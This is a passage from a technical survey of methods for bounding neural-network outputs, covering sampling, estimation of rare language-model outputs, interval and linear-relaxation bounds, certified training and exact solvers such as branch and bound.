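|---|---|---|---|
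| 3 categorical with five values each, 4 numerical | 125 | 16 | 2,000 |
| 5 categorical with five values each, 10 numerical | 3,125 | 1,024 | 3,200,000 |
| 10 categorical with five values each, 10 numerical | 9,765,625 | 1,024 | 10,000,000,000 |

The requested number of samples does not limit this, because the fourth step only adds to the list. The estimator is therefore practical for explaining one feature or a small group, its usual use, but not for finding the range over many features at once.

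Främling's earlier R package (2019) avoids part of the growth. It moves one numerical feature at a time to each of its end values, which takes 2n samples instead of 2^n, and it does not pair every categorical combination with every numerical one. For the first row of the table, it would take 125 samples instead of 2,000. But it can miss an extreme that occurs only when two numerical features are at their end values together, and the number of categorical combinations still grows exponentially.

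Främling points out that knowing the model can make much of this sampling unnecessary. A linear model needs only two samples per feature, and in an older type of network that Främling used, the output reaches its extremes at or near centres stored in the hidden units.

### A narrow spike

Madhikermi, Malhi and Främling, in *Context-specific sampling method for contextual explanations* (2021), tested sampling on an output that jumps in a narrow part of the input space. They generated 600 data points with two features. The output spikes only when the first feature is between 2,990 and 3,005 and the second is above 13. They then used different numbers of samples to explain a case on the spike, where the output was about 9,500.

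Uniform sampling did not find the spike until it used 250 samples. The paper's alternative divides the training data into groups according to its joint distribution and draws from each group in proportion to the group's size. This method found the spike with 50 samples.

Both results are consistent with the formula for missed regions. Most values of the first feature span a range of about 4,800, so a spike 15 wide covers about 0.3% of it. Uniform sampling then has about an 85% chance of missing the spike with 50 draws and about a 45% chance with 250. But a third of the training data had a first feature within a fraction of a unit of 3,000 and a second feature between 11 and 18, so sampling in proportion to the data found the spike quickly.

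The same method would do worse than uniform sampling if the spike lay where training data is scarce, unless the user knew to give that area more weight. Madhikermi and colleagues ran only this one synthetic test, and their method is meant for numerical features. The case they explained lies on the spike, so an estimator that includes the current case, as py-ciu does, would have found the high output without searching.

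### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Sampling the training data more cleverly doesn't help when an output is too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study how to estimate the probability of such an output.

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary and, in the simplest case, outputs the token with the highest score. The margin of a target token is its score minus the highest score of any other token, so the model outputs the target when the margin is above zero. Finding the margin's range would show whether this can ever happen. Wu and Hilton instead estimate how often it happens on randomly generated inputs.

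The experiments used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random inputs, such as strings of English words. All eight drew each token independently. To learn the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each source. They then selected target tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5 and allowed each estimation method about 2^16 (65,536) runs. In that many runs, ordinary sampling has about a 48% chance of seeing a token of probability 10^−5 at least once, and about a 0.007% chance for a token of probability 10^−9.

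Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target more likely. To correct for the change, they weight each hit by the input's original probability divided by its new one. The network with 50 binary inputs outputs 1 only when every input is 1, which happens with probability 2^−50 if each input is 1 with probability one half. Drawing each input as 1 with probability 0.95 makes it happen 7.7% of the time, so 1,000 draws give about 77 hits. After weighting, the estimate is correct on average, with a typical error of about 11% of the true probability.

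The difficulty is choosing the new distribution. Wu and Hilton use gradients of the target's score. Their first method, ITGIS, raises the probability of tokens that increase the score on average, treating each position separately. Their second, MHIS, repeatedly replaces one token in a text, favouring texts with high scores. It can therefore find effects that depend on a combination of tokens, such as a score that is high only when the last two tokens match.

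The other two methods don't require finding an input that produces the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the vector of hidden-unit values just before the final scores for each random input. It splits each vector into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target. A simpler method, GLD, fits a bell-shaped curve to the margin and reads the probability from its tail.

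The table shows the average loss, where lower is better. An exact estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores about 1.4, and one ten times too low scores about 6.7. The constant guess is the best single number for all targets and stands in for ordinary sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
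| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. MHIS overtook ITGIS in the larger models, which Wu and Hilton attribute to more complex interactions between tokens. When they gave QLD far more samples, it stopped improving before it matched importance sampling, so its assumption of independence must be causing much of the error.

This comparison depends on an adjustment that would not be available in practice. Many estimates were exactly zero, which the loss cannot handle, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the tests with a loss that can handle zeros. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input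 that produced them, while QLD tended to overestimate.

Parulekar and Liu also propose a method that splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one case in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on for nine thresholds, the final event has probability 10^−9. They apply this method to the margin, working with hidden-unit vectors instead of texts. It was more accurate than QLD when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, apart from a near tie on the two-layer model under one of the losses. QLD was more accurate when underestimates counted much more. The vectors the method finds may not correspond to any text, and Parulekar and Liu state that its estimates are not certified bounds.

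Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use the same kind of splitting on whole responses, without access to the model's internals. They generate random prompts, keep those with the longest responses, vary them slightly while rejecting any whose response is shorter than the current threshold, and repeat with a higher threshold. With as few as 200 runs, they found extremely long responses and estimated their probability. They tested ten models with downloadable weights and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The longest response found is an inner estimate of the maximum length. The probability applies only to the artificial prompts they build from another model's embeddings, and they warn against reading it as a rate for real use.

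A rare output can also come from the randomness in a model's replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) fixes the prompt and uses importance sampling to estimate how often the model's reply would be harmful.

A probability estimate can leave the output range unknown. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input with a chosen output. Estimating the chosen output's probability is easy, because one can treat the function's outputs as random. But if the allowed inputs are a limited set, one cannot tell from the estimate whether any of them produces that output.

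*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no samples. For normally distributed inputs, it calculates approximate averages, variances and more detailed statistics of the hidden units, layer by layer. The paper uses the method to estimate how often a value exceeds a threshold in networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, and compares it with sampling that uses a similar amount of computation, enough for 5,695 samples. The method's error stayed below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, where sampling does worse than guessing zero. However, these networks had random weights, and the method has no comparable guarantee for trained ones.

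## Guaranteed bounds from intervals and linear relaxations

Sampling finds outputs that the network can produce, but proving that the output never exceeds some value requires a method that covers every allowed input at once. The method that needs the least computation passes the whole input box through the network once, computing a lower and an upper limit for every unit.

### Interval propagation

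Suppose the inputs to a layer have lower limits l and upper limits u. As with a single linear unit, the sign of each weight shows which of an input's two limits makes a weighted sum largest or smallest. Let W⁺ be the weight matrix with zeros in place of its negative entries, and W⁻ the matrix with zeros in place of its positive entries. The limits on Wx + b are then

lowest = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

highest = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

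ReLU and sigmoid never decrease, so applying either one to both limits gives the limits on the unit's output. These become the input limits for the next layer, and so on until the last one. The calculation takes about as much work as running the network twice. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, trace the underlying arithmetic to Moore's 1966 work.

The result is always an outer bound, and sometimes it is exact where sampling fails. In the earlier network with 50 binary inputs, ReLU(x1 + … + x50 − 49), the ReLU's input lies between −49 and 1, so interval propagation gives the exact output range, [0, 1].

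In the running example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), interval propagation gives the earlier outer bound of [0, 4], which is twice as wide as the true range. The bound is loose because interval propagation treats the two hidden units as independent, even though they share the same inputs and any change in x2 that raises one sum lowers the other. Vorobyov and Ilyushin show the same effect without ReLUs. Adding x1 + x2 to x1 − x2 gives 2·x1, which lies in [−2, 2], but adding their intervals gives [−4, 4].

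*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact condition under which two linear layers avoid this loss. An input can affect an output through several hidden units, and its contribution through each one is the product of two weights. Intervals are exact if, for each pair of input and output, no two of these products have opposite signs. In the running example, x1 contributes +1 through both units, but x2 contributes +1 through one and −1 through the other, so the intervals are not exact.

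### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

Linear relaxation keeps some of the information that intervals lose. It bounds each unit by linear functions of the unit's input instead of by two numbers, so terms that cancel in the network can also cancel in the bound.

Let z be the input to a ReLU, with limits l and u. There are three cases:

- If l is 0 or more, ReLU(z) = z.
- If u is 0 or less, ReLU(z) = 0.
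- If l is negative and u is positive, then λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where λ can be any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval, 0 at z = l and u at z = u. The gap between the line and the ReLU is widest at z = 0, where it is −lu/(u − l).

In the running example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both units, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives

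y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2.

The x2 terms cancel, and since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3. With 0 as the lower line for both units, the outer bound is [0, 3]. This proves the claim that y never exceeds 3, which the interval bound of 4 was too loose to prove. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduce their DeepPoly method with the same two units in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* and obtain the same bound.

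The bound is still 1 too high. At (1, 0), each ReLU outputs 1, but its upper line gives 1.5. Any line on or above the ReLU at both −2 and 2 is at least 1.5 at z = 1, so a method that bounds the two units separately cannot get below 3.

In a deeper network, the method starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units.
2. For an upper bound, replace each unit that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each unit that has a negative coefficient with its lower line.
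3. Collect the terms, which gives a linear function of the layer before.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

The final function is linear, so the signs of its coefficients determine where in the box it is largest. For a lower bound, the two lines swap roles. DeepPoly and CROWN both work this way. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) describes CROWN.

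Each ReLU's lines depend on its own l and u, so CROWN first applies the same procedure to every hidden unit, starting with the earliest layer. For m layers of n units, the total time grows like m²n³. Running the network once takes time proportional to mn², so computing the bounds takes far longer than one run, but the time does not grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Working backwards matters most when an analyst compares two outputs. Singh and colleagues extend their example to a network with a second hidden layer and two outputs. Bounding each output separately gives [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. Subtracting these intervals puts the difference in [−1, 5.5], which doesn't show which output is larger. Working backwards from the difference itself cancels a hidden unit that both outputs share and gives [1, 4], so the first output is always larger.

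The same approach works for the sigmoid. It curves upward below zero and downward above it, so Zhang and colleagues bound it with tangents and with lines joining the curve's end points over the unit's input range. They report bounds for networks with over 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core.

### Choosing the lower line

CROWN and DeepPoly both set the slope λ of the lower line to 1 or 0, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. Zhang and colleagues compared the two choices on a seven-layer image classifier with 1,024 units per layer. They measured how far all the pixels could change while the method could still rule out a particular wrong label. CROWN's choice increased this distance by 26%.

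Using both lower lines at once would be tighter still. But Singh and colleagues point out that each unit would then have two possible substitutions, so p units with positive coefficients could produce 2^p different lower bounds.

The line that fits one unit best need not give the best bound on the output, as *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) notes. The earlier network with coupled binary inputs shows this:

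y = 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) + 3·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

The sum s = x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, so the first ReLU equals s. The second ReLU's input, s − 1, lies between −1 and 1, so its upper line is s/2 and its lower line is λ(s − 1). The upper bound on the output is therefore 1 − s + 3s/2 = 1 + s/2, which is at most 2, the true maximum.

The lower bound is 1 − s + 3λ(s − 1), and its minimum depends on λ:

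| Slope λ | Lower bound on y | Its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − s | −1 |
| 1 | 2s − 2 | −2 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Slopes of 0 and 1 leave equal areas for this unit, but neither gives the true minimum of 0, while a slope of 1/3 does. α-CROWN, a variant of CROWN, searches for such slopes by following the gradient of the bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes linear relaxation as the basis of today's leading verification programs, and α-CROWN's bounds as competitive with those from linear programming.

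Better slopes cannot always make the bound exact. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, consider a network that computes the larger of two inputs x and y, each between 0 and 1, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x). The true output range is [0, 1], but intervals give [0, 2] and linear relaxation gives [0, 1.5]. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that no finite ReLU network for this function gets exact bounds from relaxing one unit at a time, so rewriting the network does not fix this.

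Relaxing several units together can give tighter bounds, but *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that this is still incomplete, however much computation it uses. Exact answers require rewriting the network or splitting the problem into cases.

### Validity interval analysis

The methods so far use bounds on the inputs to bound the output. Validity interval analysis, which Thrun described in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* in 1994, also uses bounds on the output to constrain the inputs. It assigns an interval to every unit, including the output, and checks whether any input could keep every unit within its interval.

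The method looks at two neighbouring layers at a time. It turns the interval on each later unit's output into an interval on the weighted sum that feeds it, which is possible because Thrun's networks use sigmoids, and a sigmoid always increases. The limits on the sums and on the earlier units are then all linear, so linear programming can tighten them in two phases:

- The forward phase finds the lowest and highest value of each later unit's weighted sum.
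- The backward phase finds the lowest and highest value of each earlier unit.

The method repeats this for every pair of neighbouring layers. The intervals can only shrink, and they still contain every value that a permitted run of the network can produce. If the constraints become contradictory, no permitted run exists.

To prove a rule of the form "if the inputs lie in this box, the output is above θ", the method keeps the inputs in the box, assumes the output is at most θ, and tightens the intervals. A contradiction proves the rule. If the intervals stop shrinking without a contradiction, the rule may be true or false.

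The same reasoning works on the running example, even though it uses ReLUs. To prove that y is always below 2.5, assume that it is at least 2.5:

1. Each hidden unit outputs at most 2, so the other must output at least 0.5. Both units are therefore active, and x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least 0.5.
2. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Neither sum can then exceed 1.5.
3. If each unit outputs at most 1.5, the other must output at least 1. This is possible only at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where y is 2, which contradicts the assumption.

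This proves a tighter limit than the 3 from linear relaxation. Enough rounds would prove any limit above 2. The backward phase helps because a high output requires both units to be active, and the network is linear when both are active.

### Rules for a robot arm

Thrun tested the method on a network trained on 8,192 examples to predict the position of a five-joint robot arm's tip from its joint angles. A set of angles is safe if the tip stays above the table. To find a rule, Thrun started from a random set of angles that no earlier rule covered, widened the interval on each joint a little at a time, and checked after each step that the rule still held.

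One rule is that the arm is safe whenever the second joint is at most 90.5° and the third is at most 27.3°. It uses only two of the ten possible limits on the joints and covers 17.1% of all joint settings.

According to Thrun's text, 11 rules were enough on average to cover more than half of the input space. The paper's table of average results gives lower coverage:

| Rules extracted | Share of input space covered |
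|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

By these figures, covering half the space takes more than 100 rules. Progress slows sharply as rules are added because each rule describes a box, while the boundary between safe and unsafe settings is curved, so filling the remaining gaps near it takes ever smaller boxes. Thrun notes that no finite number of rules would cover the space completely.

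Thrun also applied the method to the MONK's problems, a benchmark with categorical inputs, and reports that it extracted compact rules from networks whose weights others had published.

Thrun says the method loses precision mainly because it treats each layer of weights separately. Linear programming accounts for how units in one layer jointly affect the next, but only the resulting intervals pass to other layers. This loses relationships between units, such as two units never being high at the same time, so the method can fail to prove a true rule. Thrun suggests nonlinear optimisation over several layers at once, but warns that efficient versions might produce rules that do not describe the network accurately. The linear programming method is also slow, because each rule requires solving many linear programs.

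CROWN and DeepPoly make a different compromise. They keep linear relationships across all the layers, but replace each undecided ReLU with approximate lines.

### Why looseness grows with depth

For a network of purely linear layers, Mao and colleagues give a formula for how much interval propagation loosens the bounds. If every input can move by up to ε in either direction, the exact distance each output can move comes from multiplying the weight matrices together and then taking the absolute value of each entry in the product. Interval propagation takes the absolute values before multiplying, so terms of opposite sign cannot cancel.

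They define tightness as the exact width divided by the interval width. A tightness of 1 means the intervals are exact. Without its ReLUs, the running example has a tightness of 0.5.

In a two-layer linear network with random weights and 500 hidden units, the tightness is about 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. Every two further layers multiply the tightness by at most 0.056, so with ten layers the intervals are more than a million times too wide. Widening the hidden layer loosens the intervals less than adding layers does, because the tightness of two layers falls only in proportion to one over the square root of the width. Mao and colleagues saw the same pattern in untrained ReLU networks.

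Repeating a single layer can have the same effect. Xie and Alanwar give an example in which each step rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees, shrinks them by about 15% and adds a new input of at most ε. The pair stays within about 4.7ε of zero. But a rotated box does not fit inside an upright box of the same size, so interval propagation needs a larger box at every step. After 50 steps, its limits are more than 22,000ε from zero. This growth does not occur if each number is only multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 at each step, as in the language-model architecture Mamba. In that case, repetition adds no error beyond what is already in the limits for the individual steps.

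Errors also build up with linear relaxation, though less than with intervals. If a unit's limits are twice as wide as they should be, the largest gap between its upper line and the ReLU also doubles. Wider limits can also make a unit that is always active look undecided, so that it needs approximate lines it would otherwise not need. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, show that errors at individual units can grow exponentially on the way to the output, so tightening the limits in the early layers helps most.

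To divide CROWN's work between two processors, Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals to bound some hidden units. The final bounds barely changed with two layers of 256 units, but they changed by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six.

### Training a network to have tight bounds

Developers can make a network easier to bound by including the bound in its training. Ordinary training reduces the error on each example, while certified training reduces an upper bound on the error over a small box around the example. This bound usually comes from interval propagation. Training on it pushes the weights towards patterns in which contributions along different paths through the network cancel little.

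Mao and colleagues compared the certified accuracy of several training methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, for pixel changes of up to 2/255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verification program proved that no allowed change causes a wrong label.

| Training method | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD: trains on the worst inputs that a gradient search finds | 81.2% | not given | 0.001 |
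| IBP-R: adds a mild penalty based on intervals | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.033 |
| SABR: propagates a smaller box inside the allowed one | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.182 |
| IBP: propagates the whole box | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.803 |

Training on whole boxes made the intervals nearly exact but lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points compared with PGD. The requirement that contributions have matching signs explains much of this drop. Two fully connected linear layers with d inputs and d outputs have d² combined effects, and exact intervals allow only 2d − 1 of their signs to be chosen freely.

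A strong guarantee does not require nearly exact intervals either. IBP-R had the highest certified accuracy in the table even though its tightness was only 0.033, because the verification program used other methods besides intervals. *CTBENCH* (2024), a later comparison of training methods, also found that the best certified models in one group of tests had a tightness close to 0.

These results are less encouraging for an analyst who receives a finished network and cannot retrain it. The PGD network's tightness of 0.001 means that its intervals are about a thousand times too wide, even for tiny input changes. The boxes in such tests are also very small, and Mao and colleagues note that typically only about 1% of the network's units are undecided over them. When an input can take any value in its full range, many more units may switch on and off, as both units do in the running example.

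### How far the methods reach in 2025 and 2026

Memory has become a major limit for ordinary layered networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin applied CROWN to a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 units. For a batch of 2,048 inputs, CROWN needed about 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor, or half that on each of two. When they also tuned the slopes and split the problem into cases, the slopes took up more memory than the weights.

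Transformers are harder to bound. Their attention step multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and then applies softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose q lies between qL and qU, and k between kL and kU. The product (q − qL)(kU − k) cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives a linear upper bound:

qk ≤ kU·q + qL·k − qL·kU.

Starting from (qU − q)(k − kL) gives another upper bound. For q and k between −1 and 1, the two bounds are 1 + q − k and 1 − q + k. The first is lower when q is less than k, and the second when q is greater. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines them. The lower of two bounds A and B equals A − ReLU(A − B), so the usual linear bounds on a ReLU turn the pair into one linear bound, whose slope the program can tune.

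Liu and colleagues tested this on ten models that classify the sentiment of a text, including TinyBERT, a small language model. Across 1,400 tasks, it gave more precise results than the previous leading method in most cases, but took more time. Even so, they say transformer verification is at a very early stage.

Other recent tests also use small models. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the contest included two image transformers, whose designers had cut the number of layers and attention heads because full-sized ones were too difficult. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) presents tighter bounds for softmax and tests them on small attention blocks. In one setting, the method proved 62.5% of cases in under a tenth of a second each, while a program that also split cases proved 50% with a limit of 600 seconds.

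Good results on a simple network may not carry over to a transformer. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) found that CROWN matched an exact solver on a toy ReLU network, but no exact solver could handle the paper's transformer. For the transformer, the paper instead compared each proven limit with the nearest counterexample found by gradient search, and the true limit lay between the two.

Many layers in a transformer rescale their d numbers to have an average of 0 and an average square of 1, which stops the bounds from growing without limit. No number can then exceed √(d − 1) in size, whatever happened in earlier layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this limit to restrict the width of its bounds at every layer. For the smallest version of the language model GPT-2, where d is 768, the limit is about 27.7. A typical value is around 1, so the limit is valid but loose.

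Xie and Alanwar obtain bounds for small Mamba-type models that hold for texts of any length. One bound covers every text that someone could write before a given document using a chosen set of tokens, without testing each one. In their experiments, this bound was informative mainly when the set contained a single token.

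## Exact ranges by splitting the problem into cases

Linear relaxation gave the running example an upper bound of 3, although its true maximum is 2. The bound is loose because the relaxation leaves open whether each ReLU is active. Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a single linear function, and a linear program finds its exact maximum. Exact methods therefore divide the allowed inputs into cases, bound each case separately, and keep dividing until the bounds are tight enough. The computation they need depends on the number of cases.

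### A ReLU as four inequalities

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Dutta and colleagues convert a ReLU network into one by giving each unit a binary variable t. If a is the unit's input and z is its output, the constraints are

z ≥ a

z ≥ 0

z ≤ a + M·t

z ≤ M·(1 − t)

where M is a constant at least as large as the absolute value of a can be.

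If t = 0, the first and third inequalities force z to equal a, and the second then requires a to be 0 or more, so the unit is active. If t = 1, the second and fourth force z to be 0, and the first then requires a to be 0 or less, so the unit is inactive. The inequalities therefore allow only z = ReLU(a). They describe the whole network when combined with the weighted sums that connect the layers and the limits on the inputs, so the largest y that satisfies all these constraints is the network's exact maximum output.

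If M is too small, the program leaves out some real inputs, and its answer may be too low. If M is too large, the answer is still correct but takes longer to find, because solvers start by letting t take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the last two inequalities then gives z ≤ a/2 + M/2. In the running example, M can be as low as 2, which gives the same upper line as linear relaxation and the same bound of 3. With M = 10, the starting bound is 11, worse than the 4 from plain intervals. Dutta, Jha and colleagues use interval analysis to choose M in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*.

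They also describe an encoding for smooth functions such as the sigmoid. It divides the curve into pieces and covers each piece with a straight line plus or minus an error margin. Each piece has a binary variable, and these variables must sum to 1, so exactly one piece applies. The resulting range contains every output, but the error margins can make it slightly too wide.

### Discrete inputs as integer variables

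The same kind of constraint can represent a categorical input. Its k one-hot entries become k binary variables that must add up to 1, which rules out all invalid one-hot patterns. The program can also represent a word's embedding, because each number in it is a weighted sum of the one-hot entries. However, the program can become large. Three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 need 150,000 binary variables, before counting the network's own units.

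Integer variables also remove the false maximum in the earlier network with three binary inputs and eight clauses. Its output is 7 for every binary input, but 8 at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Suppose a solver splits on one input at a time:

- With no input fixed, the upper bound is 8.
- With x1 fixed at 0 or 1, it is still 8, because the other two inputs can stay at 1/2.
- With x1 and x2 both fixed, it is 7, whatever value x3 takes.

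The solver must solve seven linear programs to prove that the maximum is 7, while running the network on all eight combinations would give the answer directly. Integer variables make the answer exact, but the search can still be long.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is the standard way to solve such programs. It keeps a list of open cases and the highest output found so far. To find a maximum, it takes a case from the list and follows these steps:

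1. Compute an upper bound for the case, for example by letting the binary variables take fractional values.
2. Discard the case if no input satisfies its constraints, or if its bound is no higher than the best output found.
3. If every binary variable in the solution happens to be 0 or 1, the solution is a real input that reaches the bound. Record its output and close the case.
4. Otherwise, split the case in two and add both halves to the list.

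Once no open cases remain, the best output found is the exact maximum. If the search stops early, the maximum lies between that output and the highest bound among the open cases. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi also add "cuts", extra inequalities that exclude fractional solutions without excluding any whole-number ones.

In the running example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the search can split on the sign of each ReLU's input.

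| Case | Upper bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 3 | split on x1 + x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 2 | close |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 3 | split on x1 − x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2 | close |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 2 | close |

When x1 + x2 is 0 or less, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 2, so this case needs no further split. When x1 + x2 is 0 or more, the upper bound is still 3, so this case is split again by whether the second ReLU is active. The output is 2·x1 if it is active and x1 + x2 if it is not, and neither can exceed 2. All three cases therefore have an upper bound of 2, and the network outputs 2 at (1, 0), so the maximum is exactly 2. The minimum was already known to be 0, so the output range is [0, 2].

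### Splitting inputs or hidden units

The splits in the table are on hidden units. Each split fixes whether one ReLU is active and adds a linear constraint on the inputs. The process must end, because the ReLUs have finitely many on/off patterns and the network is linear once every ReLU is fixed.

The alternative is to cut an input's range into smaller parts. Each part has narrower limits, so fewer units are undecided and the lines that bound the units' outputs fit more closely. This also works for sigmoids and other functions that have no on/off states.

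In the running example, splitting the input ranges brings the upper bound closer to the maximum but never makes it exact. Halving the range of x2 lowers the bound from 3 to about 2.67, and then halving the range of x1 lowers it to 2.5. After that, the search can discard every box except those at the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1), where one unit is still undecided. A corner box with sides of length s has an upper bound of 2 + s/2, so each further halving of both inputs halves the excess. Splitting on the two hidden units instead gives the exact answer in three cases.

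Splitting inputs suits networks with few inputs and many units. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes several programs that split inputs, ReLUs, or both. PyRAT splits inputs for small networks and problems, and ReLUs for larger networks, while CORA splits both at the same time. The contest's winner, α,β-CROWN, adds branch and bound to the CROWN family of linear relaxations. It includes the constraints from splits in its bound propagation, which runs quickly on graphics processors.

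If all the inputs are discrete, splitting on the inputs also eventually gives an exact answer, since a case with every input fixed contains only one combination of input values. But there may be as many such cases as combinations.

### Alternating local search with a solver

Branch and bound discards cases sooner if it finds a high output early. Sherlock, a program by Dutta and colleagues, finds one by alternating the gradient climb described earlier with a mixed-integer solver. The climb solves a linear program in each linear region it visits to choose the next point. When the output stops rising, the solver looks for an allowed input whose output is higher by at least the tolerance δ.

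The solver can restart the climb from any input whose output exceeds the threshold, so it does not have to find the best one. Each restart raises the best output found by at least δ, so the solver eventually proves that no input gives an output above the threshold.

In the running example, local search from (0.5, 0) reaches an output of 2 in one step. With δ = 0.001, the solver then proves that no input gives 2.001 or more. From (−0.5, 0), local search cannot move because the gradient is zero, so the solver has to find a point with an output of at least 0.001. Local search can then continue from that point.

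Dutta and colleagues mainly compared their method with Reluplex, which only checks whether an output can satisfy given limits. To find a range with it, they ran it repeatedly on ever smaller intervals until they had the range to within 0.01. Narrowing the interval around one end of the range from a width of 4 to less than 0.01 takes nine checks.

They generated 100 random networks for each of several designs and allowed 20 minutes per network. The table gives the number solved for two designs, with different shares of non-zero weights.

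| Network | Non-zero weights | Solved by Sherlock | Solved by Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 8 layers of 10 units | 5% | 100 | 3 |
| | 50% | 64 | 12 |
| | 95% | 40 | 0 |
| 10 inputs, 5 layers of 50 units | 5% | 99 | 32 |
| | 20% | 8 | 0 |
| | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Sherlock solved more networks in both designs, although many of the Reluplex runs ended in an internal error instead of running out of time. The share of non-zero weights mattered at least as much as the number of units. With 250 units, raising that share from 5% to 20% reduced Sherlock's successes from 99 to 8.

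Six networks trained to imitate functions of two inputs were easier to bound than the random ones. Sherlock took 1.9 seconds with 100 hidden units, about 8 minutes with 1,000, and just under 10 minutes with 1,500 units in six layers. Reluplex took about 2 minutes and 14 minutes on the two smallest networks and exceeded the one-hour limit on the other four. The trained networks had fewer inputs than many of the random ones, so it is unclear whether training made them easier.

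Sherlock also computed the output range of a controller with three inputs and 500 hidden units, which was [−2.688, 3.003]. For a digit classifier with 350 hidden units, it bounded all ten scores when a block of 50 pixels could vary in an image of a 5. The score for 5 stayed between 9.62 and 13.4, and no other score exceeded 5.71, so the classifier's answer could not change.

The later paper, with δ = 0.05, tests whether local search helps by comparing Sherlock with a mixed-integer solver working alone. On one processor core, the solver alone was faster for the smaller of 16 networks, and Sherlock was faster for the six largest. Three of those show how little the number of units says about the time:

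| Hidden units | Layers | Sherlock | Solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,057 | 19 | 1 hour 7 minutes | 15 hours 1 minute |
| 3,822 | 24 | 5 hours 57 minutes | timed out |
| 6,845 | 127 | 3 minutes 27 seconds | timed out |

For the largest network, the first local search happened to find the maximum, and Dutta and colleagues report that a single linear program was then enough to prove it, without any splits.

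### Where the exponential cost returns

A good starting point cannot help if the bounds stay loose until most inputs are fixed. Halving the range of every input once produces 2^n boxes for n inputs, which is also the number of combinations of n binary inputs. A method that only splits inputs is therefore practical with many inputs only if it can discard most boxes early or if most inputs never need splitting.

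A small network can prevent that. Take 51 binary inputs, let s = 2·(x1 + … + x51), and let the network compute

y = −ReLU(s − 51) − ReLU(51 − s).

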